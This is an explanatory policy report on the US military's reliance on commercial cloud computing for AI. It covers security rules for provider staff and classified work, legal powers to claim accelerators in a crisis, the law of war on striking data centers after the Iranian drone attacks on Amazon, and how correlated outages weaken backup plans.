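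Cost was one reason for the arrangement. Indy Crowley, a former Microsoft manager who helped set it up, said Pentagon officials had raised the idea of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud, but he considered that too expensive.

Microsoft said in its defense that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that another employee reviewed requests. A former vice president added that audit logs could reveal any problems. Logs make it easier to trace an attack afterward, but they don't stop a harmful command the escort fails to recognize. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers carried out an attack.

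Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. But according to ProPublica, the security plan the company gave the Pentagon in 2025 did not mention China or foreign engineers. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said he "probably should have known" about the practice.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems that same July. Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never have access, and he ordered an investigation and an outside audit. But ProPublica reported that the new rules that September still allowed engineers from friendly countries, provided that the escorts understood the technology and the provider logged every command.

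Congress then put a ban into law in December 2025. Section 1692 of the annual defense policy act covers citizens of "foreign countries of concern", according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*. The countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the ban extends to indirect access. The section also requires the Pentagon to brief Congress on its controls and any security incidents. The Pentagon did not reply when ProPublica asked that month about the investigation and the audit.

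DISA tightened the rules again on June 30, 2026. Anyone at a provider with electronic access to systems at levels 4 to 6 now needs at least the background investigation used for a Secret clearance, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a compliance firm's guide to the change. Escorts may still accompany people such as cleaners and repair workers, but an escort no longer makes up for a missing background check when someone has electronic access. On paper, this rules out the escort arrangement Microsoft had used.

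The new rules apply only to military systems. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other public bodies.

### Are large providers safer?

Supporters of commercial clouds argue that a large provider can secure a system better than a government agency can. It can pay specialists to watch for intruders around the clock, and it can fix a flaw everywhere at once. Agencies' security record supports this argument. In a breach revealed in 2015, hackers stole personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for security clearances. Much of it came from systems run by the government's personnel office.

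The opposing argument is that a breach at one large provider can harm many customers at once. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. ProPublica recounts that they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and that a federal review board blamed Microsoft's security lapses. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key that let them forge logins for many customers.

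Both arguments can be right. Suppose 20 agencies run their own systems, and each has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a given year. On average, two will be breached each year. Then suppose all 20 move to one provider that has a 2% chance of a serious breach, which would expose them all. The average falls to 0.4 agencies a year, so each agency is five times less likely to be breached. But the chance that at least half will be breached in the same year rises from less than one in 100,000 to one in 50.

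The example exaggerates the difference. Agencies that run their own servers often use the same commercial software, so one flaw can affect many of them. A good provider also divides its cloud so that a breach in one part doesn't expose every customer. The breach of the Air Force's Cloud One platform shows that damage can spread through a layer the military has added on top of its providers.

For most office work, the lower average risk is probably worth the larger worst case. The tradeoff is worse for systems that a military must not lose at the same time, such as air defense and the communications it would fall back on if air defense failed. Those systems need to be separated from each other as well as from commercial customers, and two air-gapped regions that run the same provider's software are not fully separate.

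### Separation makes it harder to borrow machines

A provider can lend a spare commercial machine to a level 2 service within minutes. At level 4 it can often do the same if the machine is already part of the approved service. At level 5 it has to remove any non-federal tenants from the machine and move it to the government pool.

At level 6, the machine must be inside an approved facility, on a separate network, with cleared staff to run it. Before idle accelerators in a commercial hall can do this work, they must be shipped to a classified facility with enough spare power and cooling and installed there. Getting cleared staff may take even longer because, as InfusionPoints notes, the government controls how quickly it completes background investigations and facility clearances. The firm sells help with these rules and wants the Pentagon to phase them in, but the delays it describes are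 largely outside a provider's control.

Returning the machines is also difficult. At levels 4 and 5, a provider can reuse storage drives after thoroughly wiping them, but DISA does not let providers on military premises reuse drives from a Secret system at a lower classification. A provider might get its accelerators back without the drives if security officials agreed, but it can't count on that when deciding whether to lend the machines.

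Keeping Secret work on separate machines can be expensive. The command in the earlier example needs 7,000 extra accelerators for a three-month war. Suppose half of the extra work is Secret. If commercial machines could do that half, renting 3,500 accelerators would cost about $23 million, and only in a year with a war. If the accelerators have to be behind the air gap before the war starts, owning them costs $49 million every year, including years of peace.

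Sharing machines among Secret missions can reduce that cost. DISA accepts software separation between these missions, so a provider can run them all on one pool and move machines from routine jobs to urgent ones. Pooling works best when a crisis affects only some commands, because in a large war most of them would need more computing at once.

The Pentagon can also prepare space in advance, with power, cooling and cleared staff ready for machines that arrive later. When it needs extra computing power for training, it can sometimes train a model on commercial machines using unclassified data, then move the finished weights onto its isolated classified systems. That doesn't work for an analyst who has to question a model about classified reports.

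Confidential computing could eventually ease the trade-off, because it is meant to let a tenant use someone else's machine without exposing the data. But DISA's 2025 guide requires dedicated equipment for Secret work, however well the tenant encrypts it. That requirement is reasonable given the doubts about physical tampering and Nvidia's design. For now, the computing available for Secret work in the first days of a war is mostly equipment already isolated from commercial systems.

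## Who gets the machines when capacity is short

Unclassified military work can often move onto a provider's ordinary commercial machines in a crisis, but other customers will usually be using them already, and the provider has to honor their contracts. The military has to wait for more computing like any other customer unless it has reserved the machines or the government uses a legal power to claim them.

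### How a provider divides its accelerators

Customers with reserved capacity come first, and on-demand customers share what is left. If nothing is left, Amazon's cloud returns an error, and the customer has to try again later or in another location. Some services instead queue the job and start it when enough machines become available.

The cheapest capacity is interruptible. The customer gets a large discount in return for letting the provider take the machine back at very short notice. Amazon gives two minutes' warning. Such capacity suits a training job that regularly saves its progress, but not an air-defense system.

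A provider can also rent out idle reserved machines as interruptible capacity if the contract allows it. A site where one AI laboratory has leased whole buildings may have very little of either kind.

### How scarce accelerators are

Providers don't publish how many accelerators are idle, so the evidence of scarcity is indirect. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that it expected to be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. More recently, Anthropic agreed to rent machines from SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer. Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if Amazon had enough machines ready.

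Capacity can be available to a customer that signs a long contract without being available next week, so Stanley's testimony about the computing that industry has available doesn't rule out a short-term shortage. He was also making the case for partnership with industry.

The laboratories' commitments are also long. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and SpaceX both last for years, so a three-month war could begin and end within either. Even invoking the 90-day exit clause in the SpaceX contract at the start of such a war would free the machines only as the war was ending.

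### Example: a site of 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a provider has 10,000 accelerators at one site. It has reserved 1,000 of them (10%) for defense and committed the other 9,000 (90%) to commercial tenants. In a crisis the military needs 4,000, or 40% of the site:

**machines to take from others = crisis need − defense reservation − idle machines**

If no machines are idle, the provider has to take 4,000 − 1,000 − 0 = 3,000 machines from its other tenants. That is 30% of the site and a third of what those tenants are using.

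If one laboratory were using all 9,000 to train a model, training would run at about two-thirds of its normal speed. A 90-day training run that began at the start of a 90-day crisis would finish about 30 days late. If the tenants were running chatbots instead, they would immediately lose a third of their capacity, and users would notice slow or refused answers the same day.

The example assumes that the work is unclassified and that the provider's service already has the right approval.

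### An interruption clause

The simplest way to get the 3,000 machines is a contract clause that lets the provider take them back from commercial tenants. The clause has to be in the tenants' contracts, because a military contract that promises extra machines in a crisis is worth little if the provider has promised the same machines to someone else unconditionally.

The contracts specify who can trigger the clause, which could be a military commander, a contracting officer or the provider. The handover can take minutes if the tenants' software is built for interruptions, but the military still needs time to load its models and data. The clause clearly covers cloud services because it is part of a cloud contract.

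The parties also settle in advance who bears the loss. A tenant that accepts interruptions pays less rent, and the military can fund the discount through a yearly standby fee. Finding tenants who will agree is difficult, because a laboratory racing to finish a model may refuse any discount the Pentagon is willing to fund. Armed forces can also bargain for a share of the machines in a land deal, as the Army has sought to do at Fort Bliss.

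### A rated order

A rated order is a government order that a US supplier must legally fill before its unrated orders if the two conflict. The power to issue rated orders comes mainly from Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and give them priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department runs the system under the regulation 15 CFR part 700.

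An order can be rated DO or DX. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. Pentagon contracting officers can put a DO rating on most purchases for approved programs. Only the defense secretary or the deputy secretary can approve a program for DX ratings.

For the example site, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A contracting officer sends the provider an order for 3,000 accelerators, with a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the regulation applies.
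2. The provider has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Some emergency orders can shorten this to as little as six hours.
3. The provider generally has to accept if it normally sells the service, and it can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. If it can't meet the delivery date, it has to reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet.
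4. It reschedules unrated customers only as far as it needs to in order to deliver on time.
5. If some of the other tenants also hold DO orders, a later DO order can't push them aside. A DX order can.

A deadline of two or three weeks to respond to an order is fast for buying missiles but slow for an operation that starts tonight. A provider can accept the same day, and many would, so the deadline matters most when a provider is reluctant or its lawyers want time to study the order.

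The regulation's definition of an "item" includes services, so it probably covers renting accelerators by the hour. It is less clear whether the government could take machines from a tenant in the middle of a contract. The system developed around factories, where a rated order goes ahead of other orders that the factory hasn't delivered yet, and a provider could argue that it has already delivered the machines to the tenant. If a laboratory controls a whole hall, the government might have to send the order to the laboratory, which could reply that it doesn't sell computing. There appears to be no public case of the government using a rated order to displace one cloud tenant for another.

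The government has applied the Act to AI computing in a milder way. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used it to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Rated orders apply more clearly to hardware. The Pentagon could use one to get ahead of commercial customers in line at Nvidia or a server manufacturer. That would help with Secret work because the machines could go straight to a classified facility. A US rating doesn't bind the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced chips, but it could redirect finished chips that an American supplier holds.

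A rating gives priority but doesn't provide funding. Under the stopgap spending law that runs to December 11, 2026, defense funds can't be used to start new production or raise production rates above fiscal 2026 levels, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. These limits could delay a new hardware program whatever its rating.

The displaced tenant bears most of the loss. The Pentagon pays the provider its usual price, and the Act protects the provider from paying damages for obeying the order. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976. It held that the protection could cover delays caused by the government's informal requests for priority as well as by formal orders. A laboratory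 that lost its accelerators would probably stop paying rent for them but would struggle to recover the cost of a delayed model.

### Allocation

Allocation, a stronger power under Title I, lets the government decide how to divide a scarce supply instead of placing one order ahead of others. It can do this in three ways. A set-aside makes a company keep capacity free for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. A directive tells a company to do something or stop doing it. An allotment caps how much of a resource may go to a particular use.

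At the example site, the government could order a set-aside of 3,000 accelerators while a crisis was building. This would avoid the main weakness of a rated order, which is that the provider starts clearing machines only after the order arrives.

For computing, the Commerce Department would normally issue the order under powers delegated by the president. An order controlling the general distribution of computing in the civilian market would also need a finding approved by the president. Under the test described by the Congressional Research Service, the material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and the government must be unable to meet its needs any other way without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The agency presents this test as a condition on Title I powers generally, but the statute applies it only to controls on general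 distribution in the civilian market, so ordinary rated orders do not need it.

Officials would probably need weeks for the findings and the drafting unless they had prepared them beforehand. The legal authority is clearer for allocation than for a rated order that interrupts an existing contract, because the statute lets the president allocate services and facilities as well as materials.

Allocation can also spread the loss. Under the regulation, an order should not make one company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. If the 3,000 accelerators came from ten sites like the one in the example, each site would give up 300, or about 3% of its commercial capacity. Most tenants could absorb that. But the military would then have to split its work across ten sites, which is much easier to do when answering analysts' questions than when training one large model.

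The government has rarely used allocation since the Cold War. One exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment.

The Act does not let the government seize a data center. The original 1950 law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

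### Are these powers in force?

They are in force as of December 5, 2026, but expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. The stopgap law signed in early September moved the expiry date from September 30. Its wording is in the Congressional Record for September 1, on GovInfo.

Congress had not agreed on another extension of government funding by November 30. The administration had reportedly suggested one through March 31, while some Democrats wanted it to end in February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward a package combining stopgap funding with the annual defense policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The talks also cover whether to block money for offensive operations against Iran. A package could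 extend the Defense Production Act, as the September law did, but the Act isn't automatically extended when Congress funds the government.

The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense: from October 1990 through August 1991 and from October through November 2025. The first lapse covered the whole of the Gulf War. The law firm Haynes Boone judged in its alert on the 2025 lapse, *Defense Production Act Lapse*, that losing the power to rate orders probably had the widest effect on government contractors.

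The government has older powers it can use as a backup. For example, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act lets the president place compulsory orders for articles and materials that the armed forces need. That wording fits accelerators much better than cloud services, so a lapse would especially weaken the government's claim on rented computing.

A few parts of the Defense Production Act never expire, including the protection from damages and the power to make voluntary agreements (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026)). In these agreements, competing companies plan together for national defense with some protection from antitrust law. President Trump invoked the Act in June 2026 to address shortages in munitions production, and made the finding that the law requires for such agreements (Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions,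 supply chains* (2026)). Cloud providers could use a similar agreement to settle in advance who would free up machines, though nobody could force them to join.

The DPA Modernization Act, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031, but restrict Title I priorities to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. In a major war, the president could declare an emergency within hours. The limit would matter more in the weeks before a war, when commanders want extra computing but the president may not want to declare an emergency.

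### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The US military has long had a prearranged claim on another private industry, the airlines. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, airlines pledge aircraft and crews for use in a crisis. In return, they can compete for the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The program has three stages, from a regional crisis to national mobilization, and each stage calls up more aircraft. The head of US Transportation Command activates a stage with the defense secretary's approval, and airlines then have a day or two to provide the planes. The airlines continue to operate the planes, and the government pays for the flights.

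The Pentagon activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet for the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991, for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. For the evacuation, it called up 18 commercial aircraft, which carried evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan so that military planes could concentrate on flying in and out of Kabul.

A similar program for computing could divide the 3,000 accelerators in the example into stages of, say, 500, 1,000 and 1,500. The provider would assign those machines to tenants who had agreed to interruptions. It would also get the machines approved for military data in advance and rehearse the handover every year. The Pentagon would favor participating providers when it awarded peacetime cloud work.

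Providers would have a weaker incentive than airlines do. The Pentagon's 2022 shared cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had a ceiling of $9 billion for all four companies together over several years. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year. A provider with customers of that size might decide that the Pentagon's business wasn't worth interrupting them for.

Aircraft are also easier to borrow than accelerators. A cargo plane can carry military freight without much modification, and an airline can put its passengers on later flights. An accelerator can do military work only if the network, software approvals and staff are also in place.

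### Does the proposed Civil Reserve Industrial Base cover computing?

Section 322 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the Readiness Subcommittee's May 2026 text, would create a program with a similar name, the Civil Reserve Industrial Base. The Pentagon would give commercial facilities peacetime work or other incentives to stay ready to support military operations.

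The program is for repairing and supplying equipment, and the text doesn't mention computing. The eligible facilities are American-owned businesses that can store goods, manage supplies, or repair and test equipment. The defense secretary could add "other sustainment-related capabilities", and a lawyer might try to argue that these include a data center that predicts when aircraft parts will fail. But the agreements are for storing, maintaining, repairing and distributing replacement parts and related equipment, so a general claim on AI accelerators would need different wording.

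Congress could still use the section as a model for computing agreements. The section allows agreements to cover the use of a company's facilities and staff in peace and war, along with security and continuity of operations. Computing agreements would need all of those terms, plus rules for moving existing tenants. Negotiators had not released the final package by December 3, so it was unclear whether it would include even the repair program.

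### Should the government have a standing claim?

The main argument for a standing claim is that it saves time. A commander facing a sudden jump in demand, like the one during the operation against Iran, can't wait 15 working days for a provider's answer or several weeks for an allocation order. If the claim is agreed in advance, both sides can also test the handover, and tenants can find out what risk they are taking before they sign a lease.

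It can also save money. The table below compares the cost of having 3,000 extra accelerators for one 90-day crisis in five years. It uses the earlier illustrative prices of $3 an hour to rent an accelerator and $14,000 a year to own one, and assumes a standby fee of 10% of the rent.

| Plan | Cost to the Pentagon over five years |
|---|---|
| Reserve 3,000 all the time | $394 million |
| Own 3,000 | $210 million |
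| Pay a standby fee, then rent during the crisis | $59 million |
| Rely on a rated order during the crisis | $19 million |

Such a fee has no established market price, so the 10% is a guess. The fee could rise to about 48% before owning the machines became cheaper.

The rated order looks cheapest only because the displaced tenants bear part of the cost. If the Pentagon can take machines without paying for the disruption, it has less reason to reserve or buy enough of its own. A standby fee partly corrects this because it appears in the defense budget every year, and Congress can decide whether it is worth paying.

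Opponents of a standing claim can also argue that taking machines from other users could disrupt essential services. A hospital or a power company may depend on the same AI service as an office that drafts advertisements, and the provider may not know which of its tenants' customers matter most. Slowing AI laboratories' work could damage national security if the military depends on their next models. A standing claim would also give foreign customers another reason to avoid American clouds.

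The government might also use the claim for other purposes. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense and turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Cato opposes most such intervention, but the concern carries some weight because the Pentagon recently threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over the terms for supplying Claude. A company that expects the government to use a claim on its computing as leverage in other disputes has good reason to resist any permanent one.

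A narrow claim on commercial computing capacity would avoid many of these problems. The government could limit it to a fixed share of each participating site, pay for it every year, and end each call-up after a set period unless Congress renewed it. Providers could exempt tenants that run essential civilian services and interrupt training jobs first, since those can pause and resume. This program would help with unclassified surges like the one on GenAI.mil. For Secret work, the Pentagon would do better to spend the standby money on accelerators and install them in classified facilities before a crisis.

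## When a data center fails or is attacked

A reservation or a rated order does not help the military if the data center has stopped working. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, and six months later the company still could not recover some of the data. Software faults and botched updates are much more common than attacks. The outages they cause usually last hours or days, but they can disable a system and its backup at the same time.

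### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

Drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, the second day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Iran’s strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Data centers are easy to disable from the air because their cooling units and generators are exposed. A researcher quoted in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) said that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline.

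Amazon's region in the Emirates has three availability zones, and the strikes knocked out two. Its region in Bahrain lost one. Amazon designs its regions to survive the loss of a single zone, so the damage in the Emirates exceeded what the design allows for. The distance between zones does not protect them from an enemy with enough drones to hit several in one day.

About 60 Amazon services were down at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. They included rented machines, file storage and databases. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride and delivery app Careem reported disruptions.

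More attacks followed before Amazon could finish repairs. Its service in Bahrain was down again on March 24 after drone attacks (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed an Amazon site in Bahrain, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire (UNN, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*). The Guards claimed more strikes in July, but NDTV's report included no confirmation from Amazon or Bahrain.

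On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline by then. Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy out.

### Was military work affected?

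There is no public evidence that the strikes interrupted US military computing. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that Amazon avoided a direct answer when a reporter asked whether the three sites hosted military work, and that the Pentagon did not immediately respond. The US military was reportedly using Claude on Amazon's cloud during the operation against Iran, but those reports don't show that Claude ran in the Gulf.

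The damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf probably didn't hold data used in US military operations. US rules require providers to keep military data in the United States or on US bases unless they get special authorization, and legal researchers cited by Georgia Tech knew of no such authorization for the Gulf. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps classified and sensitive military work in the United States. He added that the damaged sites could have held contractors' data and other material not used in operations.

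US forces could still have felt the effects indirectly. Bahrain, which hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters, had moved about 85% of its government data to Amazon's local region, according to company publications that DefenseScoop cites. Forces stationed in Bahrain also depend on local banks and suppliers.

Iran presented the sites as military targets. Its Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the centers' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". On March 11, another Iranian agency, Tasnim, listed dozens of other facilities in the region as suitable targets, including some owned by Microsoft and Google.

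Iran probably had economic motives too. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defense institute RUSI, argues that such strikes use up the Gulf states' air defenses and impose costs on American technology companies, which drive much of the growth in the US stock market. If so, Iran would still have reason to attack a data center that did only civilian work. Moving military work out of the Gulf would weaken Iran's legal case for the strikes but might not stop them.

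Iran reportedly hit data centers, and SMEX, a digital rights group, cites civil society reports that US and Israeli forces also struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

### When a shared data center becomes a lawful target

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks and reprisals against civilian objects. As the text in *Additional Protocols (1977) to the Geneva Conventions (1949) (Extracts)* (2022) puts it, those are all objects that are not military objectives. A data center becomes a military objective only if it meets both parts of a test:

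1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data center processing drone footage for that night's airstrikes probably meets both conditions. If the military has moved that work elsewhere and has no plans to bring it back, the site probably no longer qualifies.

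"Purpose" refers to intended future use, so an enemy could argue that a commercial site already has a military purpose if the armed forces have a contractual right to use its computers in wartime. The argument would be stronger if the contract named the site and the military rehearsed the handover there every year.

Under the dominant legal view, an entire building shared with civilian tenants can become a lawful military target once it makes an effective contribution to military action, the international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). Calling a facility "critical" or "essential" gives it no extra protection under this rule, according to an analysis of civilian infrastructure in Just Security, an online law journal.

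But the attacker must still take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must call off the attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt, who analyzed the Gulf strikes for Just Security, argue that if an attacker can destroy the part of the building with the military servers and spare the rest, it must do so.

It is difficult to attack only the servers doing military work because outsiders cannot see which ones they are, and even the provider may not know. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data and interrupted services count as civilian harm. Deaths at a hospital that lost its computer systems would more clearly qualify than a week without online payments.

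Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data center could also become targetable under this test if it was currently training a model used in military operations, for example to improve how the model classifies objects. Past training would not be enough.

Putting military work in its own buildings makes civilian tenants safer but gives an enemy a clearer target. Kalpouzos considers a center that supports the Pentagon's shared cloud contract targetable. Sharing buildings with civilian tenants could create legal problems for the military if it makes an attack more likely or increases the harm to civilians.

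The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but its definition of a military objective is also customary law, which binds them anyway. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) concludes that the public record does not show the Gulf strikes were lawful. An attacker is supposed to have good reason to believe that a site serves enemy forces before striking it. If Iran attacked the Bahrain site to find out what it was for, as the translated Fars statement suggests, it struck without first establishing this.

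A strike does a civilian tenant the same damage whether or not it is lawful. Commercial insurance often excludes war damage, and a provider is unlikely to disclose which of its sites host military work. The tenant's best protection is to keep a copy of its data somewhere else.

### The October 2025 Amazon outage

A software fault in Northern Virginia, Amazon's oldest cloud region, disrupted services around the world on October 19 and 20, 2025. It started with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Amazon's published account describes how automated software deleted the address:

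1. Two copies of a program were updating DynamoDB's addresses. One was running unusually slowly and was still working with an old list.
2. The other copy installed a newer list and started deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy replaced the new list with its old one. It had checked earlier that its list was current, but that was no longer true.
4. The cleanup then deleted the old list. That left DynamoDB with no address in the region, and the automation could not repair the error.

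Engineers restored the address by hand, and DynamoDB was working again in just under three hours. By then, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them because it depended on DynamoDB. When it tried to reconnect to all of them, it became overloaded. Customers had trouble starting new machines until about 14 hours after the fault began. The outage affected the messaging app Signal, the payment service Venmo and several British banks, among other services.

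Machines that were already running mostly stayed up. A customer with a spare system running could switch to it, but a customer that planned to start spare machines only after a failure might have had to wait most of the day.

The fault also affected customers in other regions, because some functions they used depended on systems in Virginia. Amazon then switched off the address automation worldwide while it fixed the flaw. Its other regions had evidently been using the same software, so a backup in one of them was not fully independent, despite the distance.

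### The outages of November 2026

A string of unrelated failures hit large organizations within a week in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the causes that the organizations and officials gave:

| Date | Organization | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and the Copilot assistant failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
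| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped nationwide for more than four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were delayed | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| November 17 | Apple | The App Store and Apple Music were disrupted | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal classified network went down | Maintenance, which officials linked to security patches |

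The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft also said AI had not caused its failure.

The NSA outage is the most relevant to the military. In October, AI tools helped find serious security holes in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did not come back online as expected after patching. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

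The NSA said its mission-critical capabilities stayed fully operational, and two people familiar with the situation told Matishak that intelligence work on the Middle East at its Georgia site did not suffer. The agency seems to have kept its most important work separate enough to survive the network's failure. But the NSA owned the network, so replacing rented computing with government-owned computing would not have prevented the outage.

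Patching quickly is still often right, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it corrects. But an agency should patch the backup first and check that it works before patching the main system, so that one bad patch can't take down both.

### How much does a second provider help?

A provider that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 0.1% of the year, or 8.76 hours. Suppose a mission can run on either of two such providers and their failures are independent, meaning that one failing makes the other no more likely to fail. The share of time when both are down is then:

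**0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001**

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so both would be down for about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that 10% of each provider's downtime comes from common-cause failures, single events that disable both. The calculation has to add those failures to the chance overlaps among the rest:

**(10% × 0.001) + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001**

Both providers would now be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year, roughly 100 times as long as if their failures were independent. Nearly all of that downtime comes from single events that disable both. Adding a third provider vulnerable to the same events would reduce it by less than a minute a year.

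| Share of downtime from common causes | Time both providers are down each year |
|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 4.4 hours |

The 10% is an assumption. Providers don't publish enough about their suppliers and software for a customer to calculate the real share, but even a small share makes a large difference.

These averages can mislead a planner. An average of 53 minutes a year might come as one outage of almost nine hours every ten years, which an air-defense center could not tolerate. The calculation also assumes an instant switch between providers. If the main provider fails four times a year and each switch takes 15 minutes, the mission loses an hour a year to switching alone.

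The formula also works poorly in war, because an enemy that knows which two sites back each other up will try to hit both. The strikes in the Emirates caused two zones to fail as part of the same event. By September 15, a customer who relied only on the unrecoverable zone had been without it for more than six months, which equals more than 500 years of downtime at the normal 8.76 hours a year.

### What two providers may have in common

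Data centers owned by different companies often draw power from the same electric grid. In April 2025, a blackout hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Backup generators can keep a data center running through a blackout like that if they start and fuel trucks can reach them.

The providers may also share fiber-optic cable routes. A customer with contracts from two network companies can still lose both connections at once if the companies' cables run through the same trench. Gorman pointed out that few international routes are available for moving work out of a damaged region, and that new routes have not kept pace with new data centers. Kahn reports that 17 undersea cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

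Many providers buy the same Nvidia accelerators, so they share any flaw in the firmware. If a blockade or earthquake stopped Taiwan's chip factories, existing machines would keep running, but every provider would struggle to replace them.

Shared software can fail much faster. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update affected customers regardless of which cloud they used. The rush to patch PHP carried a similar risk, as did an urgent fix that Oracle released for the programming language Java in November 2026, after a startup used AI to help find a bug.

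A military that buys backup computing needs to know what each provider depends on. Two data centers with different owners but the same grid, cables and security software may be more likely to fail together than two that one company runs on different continents.

### Distant copies and spare machines

A backup has to be far enough from the original data that the same event can't destroy both. A 2026 *Opinio Juris* article, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, describes the 2021 fire at an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg, France, which knocked out more than 3.6 million web pages. Some customers lost data permanently because their backups were at the same site.

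Distance slows copying, however. A signal in optical fiber takes about 1 millisecond to go 60 miles and back, and at least 16 milliseconds to go 1,000 miles and back. A database can wait 1 millisecond for a nearby copy to confirm each change, but the longer delay would slow a busy system. Operators therefore often let a distant copy lag. If the main site is destroyed, they lose the changes the copy hasn't yet received, which could span seconds or hours depending on the setup.

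The mission also needs machines to run the copy on. The command in the earlier examples needs 8,000 accelerators in wartime, at an illustrative cost of $14,000 each per year. It could arrange them in several ways:

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Sites it can lose and still have 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One site of 8,000 | $112 million | None |
| Two sites of 8,000 | $224 million | One |
| Three sites of 4,000 | $168 million | One |
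| Three sites of 8,000 | $336 million | Two |

Three smaller sites are cheaper than two full ones because any two of them can carry the full load together. But this arrangement would have failed in the Emirates, where the strikes disabled two of three zones. A three-site system can survive the loss of two sites only if each site can carry the full load alone.

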